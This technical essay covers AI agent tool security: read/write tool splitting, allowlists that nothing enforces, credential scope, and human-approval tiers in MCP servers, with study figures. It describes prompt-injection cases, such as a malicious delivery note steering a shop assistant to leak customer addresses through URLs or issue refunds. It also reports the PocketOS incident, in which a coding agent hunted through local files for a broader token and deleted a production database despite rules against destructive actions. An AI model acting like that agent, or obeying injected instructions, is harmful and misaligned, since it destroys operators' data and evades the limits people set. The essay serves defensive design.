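The tool is split in name only. If the model passes a `DELETE` statement as `sql`, the function runs it and the database accepts it. This is worse than an honest mixed tool, because a host that trusts the name will let the call through without asking. A real reading tool looks more like this:

```python
reader = connect("orders_reader")   # may only read the orders table

def find_order(order_id):
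    return reader.execute(
        "SELECT id, status, total FROM orders WHERE id = %s",
        [order_id],
    )
```

The model now supplies only an order number, and the function has a single fixed query. If a later change to the function introduces a bug, the database still rejects any writes. But the credential can't replace the other levels. The developers could keep one `orders` tool that uses the reading account for lookups and a writing account for refunds. That would limit the damage from bugs in the lookup code, but the host would still have only one tool name to go by, so it would have to ask 100 times or never.

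People who connect to someone else's server usually can't inspect its handlers. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and advises host developers not to trust such metadata by default. A tool can also change after it has been reviewed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the MCP registry, points out that the registry does not version tool definitions, so a reading tool could gain write access without the registry recording the change. Even in the fields that the registry does version, 40.6% of the servers with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier. The user's best protection is often the credential, because a read-only database key stays read-only whatever the server's code does.

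### What counts as a read

The order lookup is an easy case. Other tools appear only to read but also write, or they change something so minor that treating them as writes seems excessive.

A mail tool might mark a message as seen when it opens it. Even if the agent only needs the text, the mailbox's owner may then overlook the message because it no longer appears as new. The change is observable in Meyer's sense, so the call is a write. Fowler gives a similar example, the Java method `next`, which returns an item from a collection and also moves on to the following one. He would prefer separate methods for the two jobs, and the same fix works here. IMAP, a common protocol for reading mail, can fetch a message without marking it as seen, and a second tool can mark it when needed.

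If every change counted as a write, however, some systems would have no reads at all. The ploeh blog's *applications and their side effects* (2015) observes that the law in some fields requires an audit record of every query. Every query in such a system therefore writes something. But an order lookup shouldn't need approval just because it appears in the audit log. The record doesn't change the orders, and recording calls is one of the safeguards that separating reads from writes is supposed to support. The definition of a read therefore has to exempt records of the call itself.

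A SQL tool labeled read-only often relies on a check that the query begins with `SELECT`. In PostgreSQL, a `SELECT` can call a stored function that deletes rows. Examining the whole statement would be a better check, but it would still require knowing what every function does. A read-only account is much more reliable, though it still needs care because a function's owner can make it run with the owner's permissions instead of the caller's. The read-only label is accurate only if no call the tool accepts can write, including calls its developer didn't anticipate.

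Saving an email draft without sending it is a write, because it adds something to the mailbox. Many people would let an agent save drafts without asking, and they would be right to, because the change is private and easy to undo. Labeling the draft tool a read would give the right result in this case, but "read" would no longer reliably mean that a tool changes nothing.

The hardest case is a tool that fetches web pages. Programmers normally think of the request as a read, since most pages stay the same when someone opens them, but the model writes the URL and can send data out in it. After reading a malicious delivery note, the shop's staff assistant could request a page on the attacker's site with a customer's name and street in the URL as search terms. The attacker's site would record the URL, and the attacker would have the data without anything changing in the shop's systems. Some URLs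 also cause a change when anyone opens them, such as a link that cancels a subscription, so a tool that accepts any URL can't be guaranteed to only read.

These cases suggest a definition. A tool reads if no call it accepts can change anything that other people or programs rely on, apart from records of the call itself. The definition settles whether something changes. It doesn't settle whether a change can be undone or whether information leaves the organisation, and a developer has to ask about those separately:

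| Call | Changes something? | Can be undone? | Discloses information outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No | Nothing to undo | No |
| Fetch an ordinary web page | No | Nothing to undo | Yes, through the address |
| Save a private draft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete an order that has no backup | Yes | No | No |
| Email a customer | Yes | No | Yes |

A single scale of risk from "read" to "irreversible" doesn't work because it leaves out disclosure. The web fetch falls at the safe end because it changes nothing, but it can permanently leak a customer's address, while the deletion at the dangerous end discloses nothing.

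A developer can't always label a tool as reversible or irreversible, because the same kind of operation can be undone in some cases and not in others. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same moment. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent over budget. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. They also argue that the properties a host would need to know about can't be reduced to a single scale. Several agents can add one to a counter in any order and get the same total, but the operation isn't safe to repeat, whereas deleting a record is safe to repeat, but the order matters if another agent is updating the same record.

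Disclosure is hard to reverse because other people act on what they learn. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it, but the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier has already done in response. They conclude that the only workable control is to decide beforehand who may see an effect. For a fetch tool, that means limiting which addresses it may contact, however the tool is labeled.

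### GitLab's categories

GitLab, a software development platform, sorts its agents' tools by what they do. *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a feature still in beta, defines three categories: read tools only retrieve or display information, write tools create or modify resources, and delete tools delete or irreversibly remove them. An administrator can let each tool run without asking the user, make it ask first, or hide it from the agent. By default, read tools run without asking, and write and delete tools ask first.

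The documentation also says that a tool with no rule configured at any level runs silently, which contradicts those defaults for write and delete tools. Until GitLab resolves this, administrators would be wise to set the rules explicitly.

Each category applies to a whole tool, so the scheme works only if developers have already split their tools. The shop's `orders` tool would have to go under delete, and every lookup would then require approval. The delete category is also only a rough substitute for irreversibility, because overwriting a file that has no earlier version is as final as deleting it but counts as a write. This matters little under the default settings, which require approval for both categories. The lack of a disclosure category is more serious, since a tool that fetches outside web pages fits the definition of read and would run without approval. Salesforce's ready-made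 servers divide tools in nearly the same way and have the same gap.

MCP's annotations are more expressive here. They have separate hints for reading and for contact with outside parties, so an author can accurately describe the web fetch as a read-only tool with outside contact. But the outside-contact hint doesn't distinguish receiving information from sending it, and the destructive hint doesn't quite indicate whether an action is reversible.

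### How many tools carry labels

When a host has no prior information about a server, those annotations are often the only indication of which tools are read-only. Two studies from 2026 counted how many tools have them.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from those in the official registry that users install and run on their own machines. He tried to start each one once, without repairs or login details, and 195 worked. Of these, 72 annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and one had no tools. Overall, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no annotations, compared with only 41.5% in a smaller set of well-known servers he had hand-picked, so surveys of popular servers overstate how common annotations are.

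In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists from all 9,234 hosted servers in the registry, meaning servers that users reach over the internet. They received lists from 4,838 servers, with 98,291 tools in total. At least one hint was present on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one hint.

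A third count comes from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools.

| Sample | Tools | Share with any annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Locally installed servers, drawn at random | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Hosted servers | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| Hosted servers without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
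| The third count | 1,856 | 17.5% |

The samples differ too much to give one rate for all of MCP, but outside one publisher's catalogue, roughly half or more of the tools have no label. MCP treats an unlabelled tool as the worst case, so a cautious host will prompt the user about an unlabelled lookup as if it could delete something. A developer who splits the tools but forgets to label them may still leave users with the 100 prompts.

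Existing labels give little information about risk. The destructive hint applies only to tools that aren't read-only, and Trofimov and Novikov found an applicable hint on just 12.9% of all the tools they surveyed. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labelled destructive. Stein classed 36.0% of tools as acting on the outside world, so many tools that change things probably have no label showing how serious the change is, although the two studies drew on different collections of servers.

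Afsar recorded only whether labels were present, and Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, so neither study measured whether the labels were accurate. Nobody seems to know what share of the tools marked read-only really are. The closest evidence is on what happens when a developer describes a tool wrongly. *Atomix* (2026) presents software that holds back the effects of an agent's calls until they are safe to release, and relies on developers to classify each effect. No irreversible effect escaped in 200 trials with correct classifications, but 17 escaped when effects were given the wrong class. Nothing escaped when a developer declared that a tool touched more resources than it did. If a developer is unsure whether a tool only reads, it is safer to label it as a write.

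### Why developers leave the split out

Many APIs offer an upsert, an operation that updates a record or creates it if it doesn't exist. For the shop, this might be `save_customer(email, fields)`, which looks up the customer by email address, updates or creates the record, and returns it. This suits a program that keeps two customer lists in sync. But if the upsert is offered as a tool, a model may call it with no fields just to see the record. If the address contains a typo, the call creates an empty customer record. Developers can keep the upsert for the writing tool and build the lookup tool on a different operation.

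Generated tools divide up operations the same way the API does. *From REST to MCP* (2025) examined 116 official MCP servers and found that the vast majority run on top of a company's existing REST API, the kind that programs reach over the web, and that most of their tools are thin wrappers. Each REST request has a method, and the GET method is meant only to retrieve data, so a generator could use it to fill in the read-only annotation. But many APIs use POST, the usual method for submitting data, for searches with long lists of conditions, and some poorly designed ones change data in response to a GET, so someone who knows the API still has to review the list of tools.

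Developers probably skip the credential level most often. A typical server creates one client object when it starts, gives it one key, and uses it in every handler. A separate read-only key is another secret to store and renew, and some services issue only keys with full rights. In that case, developers can give the full key to a small program that sits between the server and the service and forwards only read requests. Building that program takes real work, and the tool behaves the same in every demonstration without it.

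### Are reads harmless, and does splitting double the list?

Some developers see no need to restrict reading. Zup let its agent read freely because reads can't modify the environment, which is true, but reads can still do harm. In the GitHub attack that Shen and colleagues report, the malicious instructions reached the agent through the tool that read repositories. They also list "privacy inversion", where an agent works out a private fact from sources that are harmless individually. In the shop, a customer's delivery instructions and order dates might together show when a house is empty. How much damage this can do depends on what other tools the agent has.

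A reading tool doesn't need approval for each call, but it still needs limits on what it returns. For the public chat agent, the tool could return only the logged-in customer's orders, one at a time, with only the columns the customer needs.

Splitting adds one tool for each tool that mixes reading and writing. The other common complaint, that splitting doubles the number of tools, is true only if every tool is mixed. If four tools in a set of twenty are mixed, splitting adds four tools, or 800 tokens per request at about 200 tokens per description. There is also no evidence that the extra tools confuse models. The small models that Paschalides and colleagues tested did no worse with one reading tool and one writing tool than with a single tool.

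Developers can often recover the space elsewhere. *From REST to MCP* reports that filtering and regrouping generated tools cut the median number per API by about a third. Merging several lookups into one reading tool still keeps reading separate from writing. An agent that only reads doesn't need the writing tools in its list, so the shop's public chat agent would still have one tool, with two actions instead of five.

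## Allowlists that nothing enforces

With separate tools, the shop's developers can decide what each agent may do. They would normally record the decision as an allowlist, a list of the permitted tools, actions, commands or targets, with everything else refused. The mistake is to write the list without the code that enforces it. For example, the comment "support agent: get and search only" in the shop's `orders` tool lists the right two actions, but no code enforces it, so the public chat agent can still pay refunds.

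An enforced allowlist can also permit too much. If the developers had listed `refund` for the chat agent and the code had enforced the list, they would only need to remove `refund`, but removing a tool from the list has no effect when the code doesn't enforce it. Developers also confuse allowlists with lists of tools that can run without the user's approval. The model can still call a tool that is missing from the second kind of list, but the user has to approve each call.

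### Five places to write a limit

The developers could put the "get and search only" rule in at least five places. The table orders them from the one that offers no protection to the one that is hardest for an agent to get around.

| Where the limit is | What it can stop | How a call gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A comment in the source code | Nothing | Neither the model nor the running program reads it |
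| The tool description or system prompt | Some of the model's unwanted calls | The model overlooks it or follows a conflicting instruction |
| The host's configuration | Forbidden calls made through that host | The call comes through another host |
| A check in the handler | Forbidden calls to that tool | Another tool reaches the same system |
| The credential's scope | Forbidden requests made with that credential | The agent finds a broader credential |

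Host configuration is often the easiest real limit to add, because it needs no change to the server. In Claude Code, for example, users can restrict tools through permission rules, hooks (small programs that the host runs before or after a tool call) and a separate tool list for each subagent, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. But these restrictions apply only inside Claude Code. If an employee connects a different host to the shop's order server, that host uses its own configuration, which may not restrict any tools.

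A check in the handler applies to calls from every host, but not to calls to the server's other tools. Suppose the shop also has a reporting tool that accepts any SQL query and uses the same database account. A model that can't call `refund` through `orders` could still change the payment records through the reporting tool.

The credential's scope covers both tools, but permissions are usually coarse. An administrator can easily bar a database account from writing to the orders table, but a rule such as "refund up to 50 euros, and only for orders from the last month" normally belongs in the handler. A credential that limits overall access works well with a handler that applies the finer rules.

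### A check that refuses

The shop's original code has the limit in a comment:

```python
def make_orders_tool(db, require_approval=False):
    # support agent: get and search only
    def orders(action, order_id=None, fields=None):
        ...
    return orders
```

This version has it in the handler:

```python
def make_orders_tool(db, allowed_actions):
    def orders(action, order_id=None, fields=None):
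        if action not in allowed_actions:
            raise PermissionError(f"{action} is not permitted")
        ...
    return orders

support_orders = make_orders_tool(db, {"get", "search"})
```

If the model now tries to issue a refund, the function stops before it accesses the database, and the model receives an error that it can explain to the customer. `allowed_actions` has no default, so a program that doesn't supply it fails as soon as it starts. The importing program sets the value, and the model can't change it because the model controls only the arguments of the inner function. If the developers had made `allowed_actions` an argument of `orders` itself, the model could have set its own permissions.

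Shook (2026), in *coding_tools/allowlist.rs*, applies the same idea to command-line tools for coding agents. One of them, `ct-test`, can run only the 18 programs on a list compiled into it, such as `grep` and `ls`. Callers cannot add to the list while the tool is running. Shook left out `find`, which people mostly use to search for files, because some of its options delete files or run other commands.

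Shook states in the code that the list checks only the program's name, not its arguments or which program on the machine the name refers to. `ls`, `/bin/ls` and `./ls` all count as `ls`, so a script saved as `ls` in the current folder would pass. The list would therefore be a poor defence against an agent that can also create files. Shook fairly describes it as a guard against unintended side effects, not a sandbox.

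A host can make a similar check. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run themselves and reach through chat apps. Its *Configuration — tool policy* describes a setting, `tools.gatewayPolicy`, that lets the owner list the permitted tools and, for any tool with an `action` argument, the permitted actions. OpenClaw removes the other actions from the schema the model receives and checks the action when a call arrives. This check runs after any hooks, so a hook can't turn a permitted request into a forbidden one.

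With this setting, the host could limit the chat agent to `get` and `search` even if the developers never split the `orders` tool. A general-purpose host can therefore restrict some god tools, provided that they follow a naming convention. OpenClaw filters only a top-level text argument called `action`. If a tool used `op` instead, OpenClaw could presumably only allow or block the whole tool.

### How well an allowlist in a prompt works

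Many developers put the allowlist in the system prompt, which takes a minute and often appears to work. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models disregard such a list. The study used 507 tool definitions based on real services, including Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each with a field such as payments, analytics or messaging. An agent's role gave it access to the tools in one field.

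Uppala then wrote 200 tasks designed to draw the agent toward a tool outside its field. Fifty openly request a forbidden operation, 50 only imply one, 50 include a claim of special authority, and 50 put a harmless request before the forbidden one. Uppala showed the model between 71 and 182 tools at a time, from both the permitted field and the forbidden one.

Each model attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, it received all the tools and no guidance. In the second, the system prompt also listed every authorized tool by name and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy, meaning a program that sits between the host and the servers, removed the unauthorized tools before the model saw the list. The figures are the share of tasks in which the model selected an unauthorized tool:

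| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Uppala's description of his method makes clear that the models had no guidance in the first column's condition, so these rates do not show disobedience. The models chose the tool that best fitted the request. Uppala's abstract, however, presents the rates as occurring even when models had explicit instructions to avoid the tools.

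The second column is the real test of a prompt, and its results vary widely by model. The list nearly solved the problem for Llama but made only a modest difference for Qwen, a model of similar size. Their confidence intervals are far apart (1.8% to 7.7% for Llama and 30.5% to 43.9% for Qwen), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who tested the prompt on one model would learn little about how it works on another.

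The kind of request also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst on requests that claimed authority, selecting a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and 22% with the list. Qwen did worst on requests that only implied the forbidden operation, choosing wrongly in 52% of those tasks without the list and 58% with it. That is a difference of three tasks out of 50, so the list gave no detectable protection. Uppala suggests that training rewards models for completing tasks, which competes with the instruction to stay within the list. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't test it.

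The zeros in the last column result from the design and are not a finding about models. A model can't select a tool that is missing from its options. If it invents a hidden tool's name, or picks one up from injected text, the proxy checks the call against the agent's role and refuses it. The role comes from a signed token that the agent's software presents, so nothing typed into the conversation can change it. The proxy's extra work took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds per tool listing on a single machine.

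The rates for the prompt probably overstate the risk for a typical agent, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task. Normally, a model that follows the prompt would decline in words when the only suitable tool is forbidden. Here it had to call an unsuitable tool from its own field instead.

He ran a second experiment without this requirement, using 140 ordinary requests that the agent's tools could handle and 100 that they could not. With the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call on 99% of the impossible requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These requests were not the 200 adversarial tasks, so Haiku's result doesn't show how it would respond under pressure when free to decline. Haiku also completed fewer than a fifth of the ordinary requests exactly as required, so some of its restraint may have been a general reluctance to call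 tools in this setup.

Even without the forbidden tools, the weaker models still made pointless calls. Llama made a call on 71% of the impossible requests. In the shop, a chat agent with no refund tool might respond to a refund request by looking up the order again, which is harmless. If the agent were also allowed to change delivery addresses, a pointless call could do some damage, and the allowlist would not prevent it.

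The experiment has other limits. Two of the models are very small. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Uppala calls a frontier model, belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models and is no longer recent. He used one prompt template and wrote the tasks himself. Stronger models with better prompts may well have much lower rates.

A low success rate is weak protection against people who can try again. If 4% of attempts succeed and attempts are independent, somebody who sends 20 differently worded requests has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. That might be acceptable for a tool that shows opening hours, but not for one that pays refunds. Stating the limit in the prompt is still useful because it helps the agent waste fewer calls and tell customers whom to ask, but code should enforce the limit.

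Uppala's proxy controls only the tools that pass through it. An agent with a shell can send a request directly to an outside service, leaving only the service's own permissions as protection.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that hosted its data with the cloud provider Railway. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent had a problem with a credential, searched the local files for another way in, and found a Railway API token. It used the token to send a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the volume, the virtual disk that held the database's files.

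PocketOS had created the token only to manage its internet domains. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the token turned out to have authority over Railway's entire API. He complains that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token, and says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known. Crane writes as an angry customer, but Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's own blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token had account-wide access, the most that Railway offers.

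The accounts differ more over the backups. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so the same request deleted them, and the latest copy that PocketOS could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the request made the backups "look unavailable in the UI", and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up any. Railway recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The deletion therefore caused a serious outage but not the permanent loss that Crane first feared.

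Crane also published an explanation the agent wrote afterward, which many people called a confession. In it, the agent admitted to guessing instead of checking and to breaking explicit rules against destructive actions, Particle.news reports. This is weak evidence about why the agent acted as it did, because a model can write a plausible account of its mistakes without reliable access to their causes. How clearly the rules applied depends on their wording, since a rule against destructive git commands, for instance, doesn't mention a hosting company's API. Whatever their wording, the rules were text for the model to read, and nothing in the path of the request enforced them.

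#### What the token allowed

An allowlist of Railway tools would not have stopped the deletion, because the agent didn't use a Railway tool. It sent the request to Railway's API from a command line, as a deployment script might. The API checked that the token was valid and had the necessary permissions, then carried out the request.

Railway had narrower credentials available. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access:

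| Access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | The specific permissions a user grants to an outside application |

He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. But as he describes them, the first three kinds of token differ in where they work, not in what they can do there. A token limited to PocketOS's production project could presumably still have deleted that project's volume. A token for managing domains should be able to do only that, and OAuth is the only one of the four he describes as having permissions that detailed.

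Users on Railway's forum noticed the same gap. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread started by sungkhum, several asked for more narrowly scoped tokens. One reply blamed PocketOS instead, arguing that customers would be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Keeping the token there was certainly a mistake, but a coding agent can usually read any file that its user can, and developers' machines tend to accumulate old keys. The deletion would have been prevented if the token had been out of the agent's reach, or if it hadn't had far more authority than its purpose required.

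#### What Railway changed

Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but not one made through its API. A limit in a host's configuration has the same weakness, because it covers only one route to an operation.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), from 1 May, announces that the API now also keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours before removing them. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays the deletion of backups too. He promises no more on tokens than that the company will look again at how it presents the choices. Railway has therefore made this kind of mistake recoverable, but not yet much less likely.

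He also recommends Railway's MCP server to people who work with agents. Users log in through the browser and choose which projects the agent may reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that it doesn't store on disk. This addresses the problem of the forgotten token. His claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because the tools limit only what an agent can do through that server, and an agent with a shell and an old token can still bypass the server.

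Railway explains the incident partly by saying that a person, unlike an agent, hesitates before a bad command. But people make this mistake too. In the forum post *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway customer describes trying to repair a database on 13 April 2026 by deleting one of two conflicting volumes. The customer used the same API operation and deleted the volume with the production data. The post mentions no agent, and the 48-hour delay would have helped this customer as much as PocketOS.

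### Lists in code that permit everything

Moving a list out of a comment and into code is not always enough. The code may read the list in a way its author did not expect, and the commonest trap is an empty list. Suppose the shop's developers wanted to make `allowed_actions` optional and changed the check slightly:

```python
if allowed_actions and action not in allowed_actions:
    raise PermissionError(f"{action} is not permitted")
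```

Python treats an empty set as false, so the function skips the check when the allowlist is empty, just as it does when nobody has set one. A developer who removed `search` and then `get` to shut off the chat agent during an incident would instead give it all five actions.

OpenClaw has two settings that appear to treat an empty list in opposite ways. *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* states that a non-empty list in the ordinary `tools.allow` setting blocks everything not on it, which implies that an empty list blocks nothing. In `tools.gatewayPolicy`, an empty list permits no tools. Either meaning is workable, but an administrator who has learned one could easily misread the other.

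The ambiguity of an empty allowlist has caused security bugs. GitHub's *GHSA-PW7H-9G6P-C378* (2026) describes one in OpenClaw's connection to Tlon, a messaging app. The software treated a deliberately empty allowlist as unset, which could silently undo an owner's decision to revoke all access. The developers fixed it in version 2026.3.22. GitLab's *GHSA-gw85-xp4q-5gp9* (2026) describes a similar bug in the plugin for Synology Chat, whose allowlist named users rather than tools. When the list was empty, the plugin passed unauthorized senders' messages to the agent, so those senders could give it work to do.

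#### Names that match nothing

An allowlist can also contain names that don't match any tool, because of a typo or because a plugin failed to load. According to OpenClaw's documentation from March 2026, if every name in the list belonged to an unknown or unloaded plugin tool, OpenClaw logged a warning and ignored the list so that its core tools stayed available. If an administrator meant to limit an agent to `query_db` and the plugin that provided it didn't load, the agent kept the core tools, including one for running shell commands.

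Another copy of the documentation describes the opposite behaviour. It has no date but is probably newer, because it lists several tools that the March copy lacks. In this version, if an explicit allowlist matches no callable tool, OpenClaw "fails closed" and stops before it calls the model. The stated reason is that a model without tools might make up their results. Both copies are hosted by third parties, and OpenClaw's own current pages on tool policy don't cover the case. Anyone who depends on OpenClaw failing closed should test it on the version they run.

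Under the March rule, a typo gave the agent more power than its owner intended, and the only sign was a line in a log. The same typo stops the agent under the other rule, so the owner will find it that day.

#### Lists that do a different job

Sometimes the code follows a list correctly, but the list controls something other than what the developer thinks. Version 1.1.0 of openclaw-claude-bridge, which runs Claude Code on behalf of OpenClaw, started Claude Code with an empty `--allowed-tools` list. The release notes claimed that this turned off every tool. According to GitHub's *GHSA-7853-GQQM-VCWX* (2026), the option only sets which tools may run without a permission prompt. The `--tools` option determines which tools are available.

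GitLab's *CVE-2026-39398* (2026), an advisory on the same bug, warns that users may have been relying on "a sandbox that does not exist", but it doesn't establish that the tools ran. The bridge used Claude Code with nobody present to answer prompts, so what happened to an unapproved call depended on undocumented defaults. Claude Code might have refused the call, reported an error or hung, so some users may have been safe by luck.

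Restricting an agent's tools by name also doesn't reliably restrict their effects. An OpenClaw administrator who wants a read-only agent might deny the `write` tool, but OpenClaw warns that the agent can still change files with `apply_patch`. Denying `write` doesn't deny `apply_patch`, even though allowing `write` enables it for compatible models. Denying all the file-changing tools is still not enough if the agent keeps `exec`, which runs shell commands that can write to files. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* makes the sandbox responsible for limiting such side effects.

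#### Gaps around the list

Even a correct allowlist doesn't restrict tools added after the code applies it. In one OpenClaw bug, described in GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), the software filtered its core tools and then added others from bundled MCP servers without filtering those.

An agent may also be able to edit the list. OpenClaw has a tool that lets an agent change the program's own configuration. Its developers at first protected sensitive settings with a denylist, a list of forbidden changes. In version 2026.4.23 they replaced it with an allowlist that permits changes to only a narrow group of settings, according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*. A denylist gets weaker as a program grows because each new setting is open to change until somebody remembers to forbid it, whereas an allowlist blocks new settings by default.

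These bugs all involve a single assistant and the software around it. They show several ways an allowlist can fail, but not how common these failures are. Nobody appears to have counted how many deployed tools have allowlists that don't work.

### Why nobody notices

Somebody decided that the chat agent needs only two actions and said so in a comment in `orders`, where the next developer would see it. The comment can make matters worse, because a reviewer who reads "get and search only" has little reason to check whether the chat agent can do more.

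Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem either. A typical test sends the chat agent a question about where a parcel is and confirms that the agent looks up the right order. It passes whether or not the handler checks the allowlist, because nothing in the question leads the model to request anything else. The check changes the result only when the handler receives a request for a forbidden action, and most test suites cover only what a tool is supposed to do.

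Saltzer and Schroeder described how people complain only about mistakes that make access too strict, and credentials follow this pattern. If PocketOS had created a token that couldn't manage domains, somebody would have fixed it within minutes. Because the token could do everything, it caused no problems until the agent found it.

Shook's code is unusual in having tests for refusals, which confirm that the list rejects `rm`, which deletes files, and `sh`, which opens a shell. But the tests cover only the function that checks the list. If a developer deleted the line in `ct-test` that calls this function, the tests would still pass. For the shop, a more useful test would send a refund request through the chat agent's own copy of `orders` and pass only if the call fails and the order in the database is unchanged.

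## Human approval that is off by default

The shop's `orders` tool has an approval step, `require_approval`, but it is off by default and all three programs leave it off, so nobody at the shop has ever had to approve a refund. An enforced allowlist wouldn't prevent unwanted refunds, because the staff assistant's job includes refunds and its allowlist has to include `refund`. The check would accept a refund whether an employee wanted it or a malicious delivery note caused it. An employee who saw the call before it ran could often tell the difference.

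### What counts as approval

Human approval means that a tool call waits until a person accepts or rejects it, and code then carries out that decision. Several common features look similar but lack at least one of these parts.

An annotation blocks nothing by itself, because a host is free to ignore it.

A flag that the model can set blocks the first attempt, but the model can then remove the block. For example, if a tool refuses to delete an order until it receives `confirm=true`, the model can call the tool again with that argument.

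A model can also ask in the chat whether to delete order 1187. Here a person does answer, but the model chooses whether to ask and how to interpret the answer, and no code stops it from deleting the order without asking.

A classifier is a separate model that reviews each call and can block it. It is the closest substitute for human approval because the decision doesn't depend on the model that made the call. But no person makes the decision, and the classifier has to infer what the user wanted.

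### Five tiers of confirmation

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, grade tools from T0 to T4 by the strongest confirmation that the server applies by default. In simplified code, the shop's order deletion would look like this at each tier:

```python
# T0: no confirmation and no label
@tool()
def delete_order(order_id):
    db.delete(order_id)

# T1: a label only
@tool(destructiveHint=True)
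def delete_order(order_id):
    db.delete(order_id)

# T2: a flag that the model can set
@tool()
def delete_order(order_id, confirm=False):
    if not confirm:
        return "Set confirm=true to delete"
    db.delete(order_id)

# T3: asks the user if possible, otherwise proceeds
@tool()
def delete_order(order_id):
    if host.can_elicit and not ask_user(order_id):
        return "Cancelled"
    db.delete(order_id)

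# T4: refuses unless a person agrees
@tool()
def delete_order(order_id):
    if not host.can_elicit or not ask_user(order_id):
        return "Nothing was deleted"
    db.delete(order_id)
```

The T3 and T4 versions both use elicitation to ask for approval, and they behave the same as long as the host can relay the question. If it can't, T3 runs the call without approval, while T4 blocks it. A T4 tool can also bypass the host and ask for approval directly, for example on a web page.

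Some designs belong in a lower tier than they seem to. A tool might return a preview of the deletion with a token, then delete the order when the model sends the token back. This is T2, because the model can return the token without showing anyone the preview. A tool that elicits approval when it can and accepts a flag when it can't is also T2. Yao and colleagues don't count confirmation that is off until an operator enables it, so the shop's `orders` tool is T0 despite its `require_approval` setting.

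### What servers do by default

To find out how common each tier is, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, taking the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 at random from the rest. They read the code without running it. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

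| Tier | Confirmation by the server | Estimated share of destructive tools | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | None | 70% | 43–88% |
| T1 | Destructive label only | 20% | 6.1–44% |
| T2 | The model can satisfy it | 8.9% | 4.4–16% |
| T3 | Asks a person, fails open | 0.2% | not given |
| T4 | Needs a person, fails closed | 0.5% | not given |

For an estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% interval 82–95%), those in T0 and T1, the server does nothing to confirm a call. The separate estimates for T0 and T1 are much less certain than their sum, because a few repositories with many tools can change the split between them.

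For the estimate, a program searched the code using fixed rules. It found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because a tool's name contained a verb like "delete" or "send". The researchers set aside 100 tools they had used to develop the program, then drew a sample of 366 flagged tools. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon labelled each tool independently, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements. The first two models agreed on the tier for 95% of the tools and on whether a tool was destructive for 89%. The final labels counted 269 tools as destructive.

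Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They chose the same tier for 58. They were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and they agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models labelled a tool destructive but the people thought its action was harmless or reversible, such as renaming a project, so the models probably overcounted destructive tools somewhat. To test the models on cases with known answers, the researchers also edited the confirmation code of 20 tools and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models got every tier right.

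The search program was a bigger source of uncertainty because it missed most of the destructive tools. When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found 319 destructive ones, of which the program had flagged only 54. None of the missed tools was above T2, and most had no confirmation at all. The 90% figure includes a correction for these misses. The published figures imply that roughly 70% of the flagged tools lack server-side confirmation, so the 90% figure depends heavily on what those 40 repositories contained. Leaving out any one repository keeps the estimate between 87% and 91%.

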